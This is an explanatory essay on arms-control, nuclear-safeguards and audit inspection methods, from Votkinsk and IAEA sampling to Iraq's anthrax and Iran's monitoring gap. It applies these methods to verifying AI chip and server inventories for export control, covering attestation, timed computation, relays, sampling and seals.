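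The negotiators agreed to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25 by the length of the second stage. It was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history republished by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union could easily repaint a canister, but it would have had to design and test a new missile to make the stage 20 centimeters longer.

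Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night, but they could not go inside. When a railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile came out, they could weigh and measure it and then X-ray it with a system called CargoScan, which showed the missile's length and diameter. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and have it opened.

The X-ray machine was still not in operation a year after the treaty came into force on June 1, 1988. Soviet engineers still had to finish the buildings, and Soviet officials still had to approve the documents, equipment and procedures, according to FAS. On March 1, 1990, the inspectors asked to scan a railcar with a missile in it, and the Soviet side refused because it had not yet agreed that the system was ready.

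The railcar sat in a building under constant American watch for eight days. On March 9 Soviet officials announced that they were taking it away and that more railcars would leave without being X-rayed. They opened the canister when the American commander demanded it, but two more railcars left unscanned that day, according to FAS. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both governments spent five days at the plant, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month, almost 22 months after the treaty took effect.

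A host who has to approve an instrument can delay it, so inspectors need a cruder test that requires no installation. At Votkinsk, that test was opening the canister. Some later rules were less strict. Under the 1991 START treaty, inspectors could look at certain launch canisters and measure them, but the inspection ended if the dimensions matched, according to FAS's *Annex 1*. This confirmed the size of the canister, but inspectors had to trust the host about the missile inside.

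### Counting warheads through a canister wall

After the Soviets deployed SS-25s at old SS-20 bases, the Americans worried that SS-20s might be hidden in SS-25 canisters. The bases had no X-ray system, but the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off neutrons, which pass through a canister wall, so an SS-20 should produce a much higher neutron reading than an SS-25.

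FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In summer 1989 an American team measured both kinds of missile at Soviet bases, and the Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later inspections the team compared each canister's reading with these benchmarks. The missile passed if the reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark; otherwise the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened whatever the readings were.

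A 50 percent tolerance is tight enough to distinguish one warhead from three. If one warhead reads 100, canisters between 50 and 150 pass, while three similar warheads would read about 300. The host could have gotten an SS-20 through by wrapping its warheads in several centimeters of plastic, which slows and absorbs neutrons, or by removing two of the three. Either way, the missile would still have been banned. The neutron test checks the number of warheads but not the missile itself, which is a good reason for the random opening.

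Inspectors under later American and Russian treaties used neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not a warhead. They measured the natural background, then checked whether an object the host had declared non-nuclear raised the count. This works well for plutonium, because a warhead with four kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium emits more than 200,000 neutrons a second. Highly enriched uranium emits very few, so a weapon made only of uranium could pass as non-nuclear. A heavily shielded weapon could also pass.

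### The nuclear inspectorate's three levels of test

The IAEA matches its instruments to the size of the shortage it is looking for. Inspectors can detect a dummy item with a quick instrument, but they need a slower, more precise one to detect a small shortage in a genuine item.

| Defect | Typical instrument | What it measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross: all or most is missing | A viewer that detects the faint ultraviolet glow of spent fuel under water, or a handheld gamma-ray detector | Whether the item is radioactive in the expected way | Old fuel glows weakly, and a dummy can reflect the glow of its neighbors |
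| Partial: a fraction is missing | Neutron and gamma detectors around a fuel assembly, or a scale for a uranium cylinder | Whether the amount roughly fits the declaration | A small number of missing fuel rods can hide within the measurement error |
| Bias: a little is missing | A small sample for laboratory analysis, plus accurate weighing | The exact composition, usually to within a fraction of a percent | Results can take weeks and describe only the sampled container |

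Inspectors combine instruments when they check, for example, a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. A scale cannot distinguish natural from enriched uranium because they weigh practically the same. A gamma detector outside the cylinder can measure the enrichment, but only in the outer centimeter or two, because the solid uranium absorbs its own gamma rays. A host could in principle put the right material near the wall and something else in the middle, much as De Angelis put oil on top of water. Laboratory analysis of a sample can settle the question if the sample is representative.

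An AI server whose chips run a few percent slower than declared has a bias defect, but this is unlikely to matter for export control. An inspector of AI servers therefore needs tests for gross defects that hold up against a host who has prepared for them, and reasonably good tests for partial defects, but doesn't need laboratory analysis.

### Seven tests for an AI server

The times below are estimates for one server. They assume that the inspector chooses it, and that she chooses fairly.

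| Test | What a pass proves | Cost | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | Somebody attached the expected number | Seconds | Any replica with a copied or moved label |
| Weigh it | The case holds about the right mass | Two minutes and a floor scale | An empty case with steel plates inside |
| Open the case | Parts of the right shape are there | Up to 30 minutes and a technician | Dead or older chips under the right heat sinks |
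| Power it on | A computer inside works | An hour or more, with a suitable supply | A cheap computer that displays a false inventory |
| Attestation | The chip with a particular key has just replied | Seconds, once the server is running | The right chip, brought in for the day or replying from elsewhere |
| Timed computation | Something fast enough did the work | Minutes, once the server is running | Borrowed chips, or a fast machine elsewhere |
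| Power and cooling load | The equipment turns the expected power into heat | Minutes with a meter | Electric heaters or other machines |

Label reading failed in the Supermicro case, where a hair dryer was enough to defeat it. Weighing is nearly as quick and would catch a careless replica, since Nvidia's eight-chip H100 system weighs about 130 kilograms. One team could have weighed all 2,107 units in the August 2025 audit in about 70 hours of work. Weighing would catch careful hosts only once, because they could then cheaply add steel to their replicas to match the real weight.

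Inspectors could X-ray some cases instead of opening them. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan) describes a cargo scanner at the Port of Tacoma that was developed directly from the Votkinsk machine. A similar scanner should show whether a sealed carton holds eight dense modules or an empty frame. Neither X-raying a case nor opening it would show whether the chips work.

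Switching a server on is a stronger test, because a replica would have to function to pass. The warehouse may not have enough power, in which case the inspector either brings a generator or takes the units she chose to a test bench. Some newer equipment is harder to test this way. One of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation systems fills a rack with 72 chips, needs around 120 kilowatts and uses liquid cooling, so it can run only in a data center with the right power and cooling.

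The inspector should also start the server from her own drive. Otherwise the host controls the hardware list she sees, and a $300 computer inside the case could display it. Even her own software can be misled if it relies only on the model name the hardware reports. Sellers of counterfeit graphics cards have long altered cheap cards to report the name of an expensive model.

### How attestation works

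Attestation avoids that problem because the chip has to use a secret. Nvidia supports it on the H100 and later data-center chips as part of confidential computing, a feature meant to protect a customer's data from the company running the server. An inspection would go roughly like this:

1. At the factory, Nvidia stores a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone may see.
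2. The inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number, along with a record of the firmware it is running, using its secret key.
4. The inspector's computer checks the signature against the certificate, and checks that Nvidia issued the certificate and has not withdrawn it.

A replica has no such key, and a recording of an old reply fails because the random number is new each time. The inspector also learns which chip replied, so she can check it against the maker's sales records if the maker shares them. A genuine chip borrowed from another buyer would pass a speed test but have the wrong identity.

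The method depends on Nvidia, which made the chips, issues the certificates and earns money from the customers under inspection. Someone with a good laboratory might also extract a key from a chip. Each chip broken this way would yield one identity, and anyone who compared the servers' replies could see if two of them used the same one. Servers also may not come set up for confidential computing, so the inspector may need the maker's help to turn it on.

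### Timing a calculation

A timed computation tests a chip's speed directly. Suppose the inspector has a chip multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns. At two bytes per number, each matrix takes 20 gigabytes, so the two inputs and the answer fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The job takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ additions and multiplications. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ of these a second, so it needs at least two seconds. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 would need at least six seconds, and longer in practice because the two inputs don't fit in its memory. A laptop's processor would need perhaps half an hour.

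The inspector doesn't need an H100 of her own to check the answer. If the tables are A and B and the chip's answer is C, she picks a random column of zeros and ones, x, and checks whether A(Bx) equals Cx. This takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, about 33,000 times fewer than the original job. Each check catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so 20 checks with different random columns would miss one at most about once in a million times. She has to allow for rounding, and should set the time limit by running the job on a server she knows is genuine.

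This is also a good test for a partial defect. If the inspector gives eight different problems at once to a server declared to have eight chips, and it has only four, it will take about twice as long. The operator can't hide the shortage by reusing an answer.

### Borrowed chips and relayed answers

A relay can defeat both attestation and timing. The replica in front of the inspector passes her question over a network to a genuine server, perhaps in another country, and passes back the reply. The signature is valid and comes from the right chip. The relay adds milliseconds, which hardly matter in a calculation that takes seconds. Careful timing of short replies can limit how far away a chip could be, but that is a form of remote location check. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends backing up such checks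 with physical inspections. It also rates video and mail-in inspections as less robust than remote location checks.

An inspector on site can unplug the network cables. A hidden radio could still relay an attestation reply from a chip elsewhere, since the reply is only a few kilobytes, so she should also run a test that would force a relay to carry far more data. If she loads a 20-gigabyte table from her own drive and requires the result within ten seconds, a relay would have to send at least 16 gigabits a second, far more than a concealed mobile connection is likely to manage. Confidential computing can tie this test to the chip's identity. Her software sends the table over an encrypted connection to the chip that signed the reply, so only that chip can read the data. Inspectors would have to try this combination against people paid to beat it before relying on it.

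A power meter on the server's supply also makes the test harder to fake. When the calculation starts, an eight-chip server should go from idling to around ten kilowatts within moments and start blowing out hot air. The host could hide heaters in the case and switch them on in step with the relay, but he would have to build this in advance and make it work at times the inspector picks. For a whole data center, the power company's records are better evidence, because the host does not keep them. A thousand such servers would need about ten megawatts, plus cooling. A cryptocurrency mine can use the same amount, so the records can support the other tests but not replace them.

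A relay also requires the host to reach the genuine servers. If he has sold them to a customer in China, that customer must keep every tested server connected and idle during the test. The host might arrange this for five servers but would have great trouble doing it for 200 at once.

Borrowing is harder to stop when the host owns the chips. He can truck declared servers from one of his sites to another for the day, and they will pass all seven tests because the right machines are there and working. If the maker's list assigns each chip to a building, the inspector will notice that these belong somewhere else. If it doesn't, she will need a colleague inspecting the other site at the same time, or a seal that shows whether the servers moved after she left.

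## How many items to test, and matching the count to the records

Starting up and testing a server takes an hour or more, so one technician would need about a year to test the 2,107 units in the August 2025 Supermicro audit. Inspectors therefore test a sample. A small sample can be enough, as long as the inspector picks it and the test can expose a fake.

### The sample size nuclear inspectors use

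An inspector who finds one fake knows that something is wrong. The IAEA therefore judges a sampling plan by the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to matter, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

Suppose a store holds *N* items, *d* of them are fake, and the inspector tests *n* items chosen at random. Each fake has a chance of *n*/*N* of landing in the sample and 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of it. The chance that all *d* stay out is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If β is the chance of missing them all that the inspector is willing to accept, she sets the two equal and solves for *n*:

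*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

She rounds the answer up. The result is usually a little larger than necessary because the formula treats the fakes' chances of being missed as independent. They are not quite independent, because once one fake is left out, the sample has to come from the remaining items, so the next fake is slightly more likely to be picked.

The IAEA's statistics manual for its inspectors (1982) gives the example of a plant with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium. The inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kilograms, which would require a diverter to empty 75 items (*d* = 75). To keep the chance of missing the loss to 5% (β = 0.05), they must test 470 items. In another example, a store has 360 items, each containing 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. A loss of 8 kilograms means about 21 empty items, and the inspectors must test 48.

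The same formula gives these sample sizes for the 2,107 servers, with a 5 percent chance of missing every fake:

| Fakes among the 2,107 | Tests by the formula | Tests by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3 | 1 |
| Half (1,053) | 6 | 5 |
| 10 percent (211) | 30 | 29 |
| 5 percent (105) | 60 | 58 |
| 1 percent (21) | 281 | 279 |
| A single server | 2,002 | 2,002 |

The formula works badly when nearly all the units are fake, but inspectors don't need it in that case. If all the units are replicas, the first working test exposes the fraud. If half of the units in the Supermicro audit were replicas, five tests would probably have been enough to find one.

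For β = 0.05, an inspector can closely estimate the number of tests needed by dividing 3 by the share of fakes, which gives 60 tests for 5 percent and 300 for 1 percent. The IAEA reaches almost the same rule by treating the inspection as a contest in which the diverter falsifies the items that give him the best chance of escaping detection, and the inspector chooses her sample sizes to counter him. In the uranium example, this gives 479 tests instead of 470.

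### Choosing how many fakes matter

Someone has to choose *d* before the visit, and that choice matters more than the arithmetic. A host who replaced only 20 of the 2,107 servers would withhold about $7 million worth, at $350,000 each, and a sample of 60 would miss all 20 more than half the time.

A fixed number of fakes is also easier to hide in a larger stock. If 5 percent of the servers are fake, sixty tests are just as likely to find one among 100,000 servers as among 2,107. But 5 percent of 2,107 is 105 fakes, and an inspector who wants the same chance of finding one of 105 fakes among 100,000 servers needs 2,813 tests. The IAEA uses a fixed quantity because a bomb needs a certain amount of material however big the plant is. An agency worried about a secret AI cluster should also use a fixed number of chips, so a big operator should expect more tests than a small one.

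If inspectors test the same proportion of servers in every warehouse, the host gains nothing by putting all the fakes in one of them. With 60 tests for 2,107 servers, each fake has about a 1 in 35 chance of being tested, whichever warehouse it is in. This works only if inspectors visit every warehouse.

Large items need their own sample. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the assumption in the IAEA's standard plans that every item in a group holds the same amount of material. Suppose an operator has 100 racks of 72 chips as well as its eight-chip servers. To divert 840 chips, it would have to replace 105 servers or only 12 racks. The inspector should therefore test about 23 of the 100 racks, whereas testing one in 35 would cover only three.

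A host might instead take one chip out of each of 840 servers. Every server would still switch on and pass a simple power-on test. But he would have to tamper with 40 percent of the stock, so testing eight servers would be enough if the test could detect one missing chip. Likewise, in the IAEA's uranium example, inspectors would run a quick test on 470 items but a test that can detect a shortage of one-fifth on only 96.

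### When the test can miss a fake

So far the calculations have assumed that a fake always fails the test. Write *s* for the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it exposes a fake, and *f* for the share of fakes. Each randomly chosen item then has a chance *s* × *f* of being a fake that the test exposes. If the sample is a small part of the stock, the detection probability is about

1 − (1 − *s* × *f*)^*n*

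With 5 percent fakes, the results are:

| Sensitivity *s* | Detection with 60 tests | Tests needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | About 60 |
| 0.5 | 78% | About 120 |
| 0.1 | 26% | About 600 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row applies to an inspector who reads the labels on replicas when those labels are well copied. She could read all 2,107 labels and learn nothing about whether the servers work, so a single power-on test would be more useful.

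The IAEA allows for this by assuming that each method of checking can detect only losses above some threshold. If inspectors tip a container to feel whether it is about the right weight, they should notice when more than half the contents are missing. When planning inspections, the agency assumes that this method will not detect a smaller loss.

The middle rows of the table also depend on each fake having an independent chance of being caught. That may be true if careless work left one in ten with a crooked label. But suppose all the replicas are identical, and the inspector has a 10 percent chance of knowing what gives them away. If she doesn't know, she will pass every one, so her chance of detecting the fakes is at most 10 percent however many she inspects.

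More tests also mean more false alarms. Suppose one genuine server in a hundred fails to start because of a loose cable or a dead part. The chance that at least one genuine server will fail is about 45 percent in a sample of 60 and 94 percent in a sample of 280. A genuine server that fails to start still has real chips inside, so the inspector should open any server that fails and test it another way before reporting a violation.

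### Picking the sample on the spot

These probabilities hold only if every item on the site has a known chance of selection. The inspector needs a complete list, preferably from the maker's sales records, because a server that the host leaves off the list can never be in the sample.

The inspector should number the lines on the list and draw random numbers after she arrives. The IAEA manual describes how to do this with a printed table, a pocket calculator or a computer. If she sends the host her selection a day earlier, he only has to make sure that those 60 of the 2,107 servers are genuine, and he may own that many genuine ones.

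A host may complain that the inspector rigged the draw. The two can settle this by each writing down a number in secret and then adding the numbers together. Neither can control the result without knowing the other's number. If there are 2,107 servers, and the inspector writes 1,500 and the host writes 900, the total is 2,400. That is more than the number of servers, so they subtract 2,107 and test server 293.

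The inspector must then walk to server 293 herself. If a forklift driver fetches it from behind a partition, the host can send out a genuine server with a freshly printed label for number 293, then relabel the same server for each later test. The host could pass all 60 tests this way even if the other 2,106 units were decoys. Reading the identity stored in the chip would expose the trick, because the same identity would appear each time.

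Sampling from the list finds servers that are missing or fake, but not servers the host never declared, so the inspector should also pick some from the floor and look for them on the list. She can run a few extra tests on anything that looks odd, such as a pallet in a locked corner. These should be in addition to the random tests, because a host who knows what inspectors find suspicious can put fakes where nothing looks odd.

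### Counting every site at once

Suppose an operator declares 2,000 servers at each of two sites but has only 2,000 altogether. Inspectors count the first site on Monday and the second on Friday. If a truck holds 50 servers, the operator can move all 2,000 to the second site in 40 truckloads between the two counts, and the inspectors will count 4,000 in total.

Two teams counting on the same day would find the shortage. A single team can also find it if nothing leaves any site until the last count is finished and somebody watches the exits. Data centers rarely move installed servers, so freezing movement should disrupt the operator little, though it would be a nuisance at a busy warehouse. Servers already in transit need a separate count, or inspectors will count them twice or not at all.

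Samples can also reveal the double counting if inspectors record chip identities. If both sites present the same 2,000 servers and inspectors test 60 at random at each, the chance that at least one server appears in both samples is about 84 percent. The chance is this high because each server in the second sample could match any of the 60 in the first. If the sites share only 200 of their 2,000 servers, it falls to about 16 percent. Comparing the identities of all the servers would find every repeat, and software could collect them from running machines without anyone visiting each one.

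### McKesson & Robbins and the stock nobody looked at

Auditors in the United States have had a duty to see their clients' inventory only since 1939. The year before, investors had learned that McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, had invented much of its inventory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, published its findings in 1940 (reprinted as SEC 1968). About $19 million of the $87 million in assets that the company reported for 1937 did not exist, including $10 million of inventory and $9 million that customers supposedly owed.

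McKesson's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. One of his brothers was assistant treasurer under a false name, and another ran shipping and warehousing. A third, outside the company, ran the dummy firms it pretended to trade with. McKesson claimed to buy crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who supposedly kept the goods in their own warehouses until an agent sold them overseas.

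The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 accounts, according to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body. They compared the inventory sheets with the company's stock records, checked the arithmetic and looked up drug prices in trade journals. They also got letters about the stock directly from the five suppliers, but the letters were forged. The documents agreed because the same conspirators had produced them. A Price, Waterhouse man called the drug department "the best-run department in the business" when the news broke, according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*.

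Until about 1935, the drugs supposedly passed through the company's plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, so an auditor could have asked to see them. At the time, many accountants thought checking the records was enough. The firm argued that no practical system could stop a president who conspired with key employees, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of guarding against them.

The SEC disagreed. It also rejected the idea that the auditors should have examined every transaction, since that would only have given them more of the same fictitious documents to read. Their test had almost no chance of detecting the fraud, so a larger sample would have added little. The commission thought sampling was a sound method but wanted auditors to have "physical contact with the inventory."

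The accountants had already changed their rules. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) contains the version they approved in September 1939. Where stock is a material part of the accounts, the auditor must be present at the count "wherever practicable and reasonable," and may require physical tests. The institute also made it normal practice to ask customers directly whether they owed the money, a step Price, Waterhouse had skipped at Coster's request.

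For goods in an outside warehouse, though, the rule accepted a letter from the warehouse and required further inquiries only if the amount was significant. McKesson had claimed to keep its nonexistent drugs in outside warehouses and had supplied forged letters as proof. An auditor who only collected letters could therefore have missed the same fraud again, while further inquiries might have caught it. AI companies often rent data center space, so an inspector who accepts the landlord's letter takes the same risk.

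### Making the books balance

Once she has a reliable count, the inspector can compare it with the records. Reconciliation means checking that

received − shipped − scrapped = present

Suppose the maker's records show that it delivered 2,400 servers to an operator, and the operator reports selling 180 and scrapping 113. That leaves 2,107. If the inspector counts that many genuine servers, the total matches the records.

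The records would also balance if the operator had scrapped 13 servers, sold 100 to a smuggler and written down all 113 as scrapped. A count cannot reveal this, because the servers are gone from the site either way. Each figure needs support from someone other than the host. The maker can supply the delivery figures and the buyers can confirm the sales, but the host is often the only source for the number scrapped.

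Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance for bulk material such as uranium powder. They don't expect the difference between the records and the measured amount to be exactly zero, because scales and laboratory tests have errors. A diverter could take a little material, leave the records alone and hope the loss passes as measurement error, so inspectors compare the difference with the errors they would expect. Servers are counted in whole numbers, so measurement error can't explain a gap, but a record-keeping mistake can, such as entering the same delivery twice.

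### Iraq's missing anthrax

The ceasefire terms of 1991 also required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. It later said it had secretly destroyed the hidden ones in the summer of 1991, along with most of the documents. The inspectors could confirm some of this but couldn't measure how much material Iraq had destroyed.

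Inspections in Iraq stopped in 1998 and resumed in November 2002 under a new UN body, UNMOVIC. Its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (March 6, 2003) set out 29 groups of open questions. The chapter on anthrax compares the amount Iraq made with the amount accounted for, and nearly every figure is in doubt.

Iraq had declared 8,445 litres of anthrax. Earlier UN inspectors had estimated that it could have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres based on its equipment, or 15,000 to 25,000 based on its missing supplies of bacterial growth medium. UNMOVIC had information that in 1991 Iraq held about 7,000 litres more biological agent, most likely anthrax, than it had declared. It calculated that two plants could have produced that much in the first two weeks of 1991. This would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen.

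Iraq said it had destroyed the remaining stock at its Al Hakam plant in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC thought this improbable, because Iraq had been cleaning the plant to hide its purpose and expected inspectors at any time. It concluded there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived 1991 and might still exist.

The inspectors had real evidence that records were missing, but they had found no stored anthrax. The Arms Control Association reported that UNMOVIC had detected no banned activity from 1998 to 2002, and that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the inspectors praised Iraq's cooperation on process but found too little evidence that it had disarmed.

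Governments that wanted to act focused on the missing evidence. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had already dwelled on anthrax in his February speech to the Security Council, according to The Washington Times (2005). On March 11, nine days before the invasion began, the White House's *Global Message* (2003) publicized the 29 groups of unresolved issues, including the anthrax.

The Iraq Survey Group, commissioned by the US defense secretary and the director of central intelligence, then searched the country. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *Finding the Truth* by Duelfer, who led it in its later months. Its investigators could question captured officials who no longer answered to Saddam Hussein. The group concluded that Iraq had given up its banned weapons in 1991 and had no stockpiles when the war began, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had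 No WMD When Invaded* (2004).

| Question | UN inspectors before the war | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Had Iraq declared all its anthrax? | No | No |
| Did Iraq destroy the stock at Al Hakam, as it said? | Very probably not | No: staff moved anthrax elsewhere and dumped it |
| Did Iraq still have anthrax? | About 10,000 litres might still exist | It had no stockpile |
| What happened to the missing chemical weapons? | Records did not account for 6,500 bombs | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; only a few old munitions remained |
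| Had Iraq restarted its programs? | Inspections had detected no sign of it | No active chemical, biological or nuclear program |

The UN inspectors did well on the questions they could investigate by looking. They were also right that Iraq's account of the anthrax was false. The mistake was to presume that Iraq still had the anthrax it could not prove it had destroyed.

According to the Washington Times's account of what the Iraq Survey Group learned, Rihab Taha, who had run Al Hakam, told interrogators that her staff took anthrax away in April 1991 and stored it in a bungalow near a presidential palace west of Baghdad. Later that year they treated it with chemicals and dumped it on ground surrounded by a barracks of Saddam's special guard. One of the interrogators later dated the dumping to July 1991, according to Fox News (2015). The Iraq Survey Group found that the main reason the staff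 gave for hiding this from the UN was fear of what the regime would do if it learned where they had put the anthrax.

Iraq's leaders therefore may not have known what had happened to the country's anthrax. UNMOVIC had told Iraq to present any that remained or prove what had become of it. Iraq had none to present, and the people who could have explained were afraid to. Companies can have the same problem on a smaller scale when a warehouse manager loses track of equipment and hides the loss from head office.

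The Iraq Survey Group's account has gaps too. It depends largely on what prisoners said, and the group judged that one batch of three tons was only part of the anthrax Iraq had not declared. Another member of Taha's staff had told UN inspectors in 1997 that he dumped tanks of anthrax in the desert north of Baghdad. Nobody can now measure how much was dumped at either place.

Inspectors still had good reason to doubt Iraq's word in 2003, because it had denied having a biological weapons program until 1995. But a gap in the records can mean that the goods are hidden, that somebody destroyed them without recording it, or that they never existed. The last possibility is especially likely when investigators estimate production from the capacity of the equipment, because few factories run at full capacity. Inspectors who find a gap should keep searching and may want to stop further deliveries,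 but they need evidence of the goods themselves before they report a hidden stockpile.

Data centers could easily create a similar gap by accident. The 2,107 servers would hold 16,856 chips, and if 2 percent failed each year, about 337 would be thrown away annually. After three years the operator would be short about 1,000 chips, the same shortage as if 126 servers had been stolen. An honest operator without records could not prove where the chips had gone. Unlike anthrax, failed chips are easy to keep. The operator can store them in a box until an inspector has counted them and checked their serial numbers, and then destroy them in front of her.

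## Seals, cameras and the custody of samples

The box of failed chips helps only if nobody can swap its contents unnoticed between visits, so the inspector closes it with a seal before she leaves. The seal has to show at the next visit whether anyone has opened the box, but it doesn't have to keep people out as a lock does. Many seals also carry a tag, which is a mark or number that identifies an object.

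### How nuclear inspectors cover the days between visits

After measuring a container of uranium, an IAEA inspector seals it so that she doesn't have to measure it again every month. If the seal is intact at her next visit, she relies on the earlier measurement. The agency calls this maintaining continuity of knowledge.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's simplest seal is a small metal capsule that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Before issuing one, technicians in Vienna photograph the random marks inside it. The inspector later cuts the wire, fits a new seal and sends the old one back, and the technicians compare its marks with the photograph. This makes it hard to substitute a counterfeit, but the agency may not discover tampering until weeks after the visit. With a fiber-optic seal, the inspector can photograph the pattern of light at the ends of the cable and compare it with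 the original on the spot. An electronic seal sends light through its cable continually and logs the time of every opening.

The agency uses cameras to watch things that are too big to seal or in constant use, such as a pool of spent reactor fuel. The cameras take still pictures at an interval shorter than the time a diverter would need. If a crew needs 30 minutes to lift out a fuel cask, a camera that takes a picture every 10 minutes should catch them about three times. Each camera signs its images digitally so that the operator can't substitute old ones.

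Where material is hard to measure again, the IAEA monitors it with two methods that should not fail for the same reason, typically a seal and a camera. If each gives an unusable result 5 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail 0.25 percent of the time. A power cut can stop a camera but leaves a metal seal intact, whereas two cameras on the same supply would both stop. If both methods fail, the inspector has to measure the material again.

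Many of these devices can also send their data to Vienna if the host state agrees, so the agency learns within a day that a camera has failed, rather than at the next visit.

### How well seals reveal tampering

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years attacking more than 200 kinds of seals. It found that it could open and reclose every kind without the usual inspection catching it, usually within minutes. Expensive electronic seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. The team also found that inspectors could catch many of these attacks if they knew what to look for and spent a little longer on each seal.

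These were specialists with time to practice, so the results don't show how often ordinary hosts defeat seals, though a rich diverter can hire specialists too.

A host is more likely to be caught if he opens many seals than if he opens one. If an inspector has an independent, even chance of noticing each reclosed seal, a host who opens ten has about one chance in a thousand of escaping detection. But if he recloses them all with the same trick and she doesn't know it, she will probably miss all ten, as with identical replicas.

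### Iran's cameras and the gap since June 2025

Under its 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts. Basic nuclear inspections don't cover those workshops. In February 2021 Iran stopped handing over the recordings but left the cameras running. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticized it, Iran removed 27 of the cameras. About 40 others stayed because Iran's basic agreement with the agency required them.

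The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to piece together what had happened. The agency later concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made. An inspector who returns after a gap in monitoring can weigh a stock of uranium, but centrifuge parts may be in any building in the country, and only the maker's records show how many there should be.

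Records can be enough to check a declaration if the host cooperates. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors examined years of operating records from its enrichment plant and concluded that the country's declared stock of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. The work took about two years, even with a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed.

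Iran's second gap is much wider. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the damaged ones. The last known stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade, according to Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month, so by November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks. In the latest quarter, the agency inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

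The agency has never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors never took a first measurement there, so they have no earlier knowledge to restore.

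Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on inspections could not proceed while President Trump was threatening to attack again. The threat is a real obstacle, since nuclear sites were also among the targets of the war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and said it was committed to resuming inspections when conditions allowed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling."

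If inspectors return, they will have to find the containers, check any seals that survived, then weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment. Bombs may have buried or burst some containers. A shortage could therefore mean that Iran has hidden the missing uranium or that nobody can recover it, which would leave the agency with much the same problem that inspectors had with Iraq's anthrax.

### The custody of a sample, step by step

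A sample taken off the site needs protection too, because a host who can't clean a room may be able to swap the wipe that an inspector rubbed on its wall. Chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held the sample, with safeguards that would show tampering. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has one of the most careful procedures. In outline:

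1. **Taking.** The inspectors take the sample or watch the host's staff take it. They use clean equipment and carry blanks, which are clean materials that they handle in the same way.
2. **Splitting.** They divide the sample in front of the host, who may keep a portion and have it analyzed.
3. **Sealing.** Each portion goes into a container with a numbered seal. The paperwork records the number, place and time.
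4. **Transport.** Everyone who takes charge of the container signs for it. The OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands checks the seals on arrival.
5. **Coding.** The laboratory divides the sample again and replaces its name with a code. It adds control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical.
6. **Analysis.** At least two outside laboratories analyze the coded samples separately. The OPCW picks them from a list of laboratories that must keep passing its tests.
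7. **Retention.** The OPCW keeps a sealed portion in case somebody disputes the result.

The controls measure both kinds of error. A laboratory that reports nerve agent in a clean control has raised a false alarm, probably through contamination, and one that finds nothing in a spiked control could miss a real violation. The analysts can't tell controls from real samples, so they can't take extra care with either.

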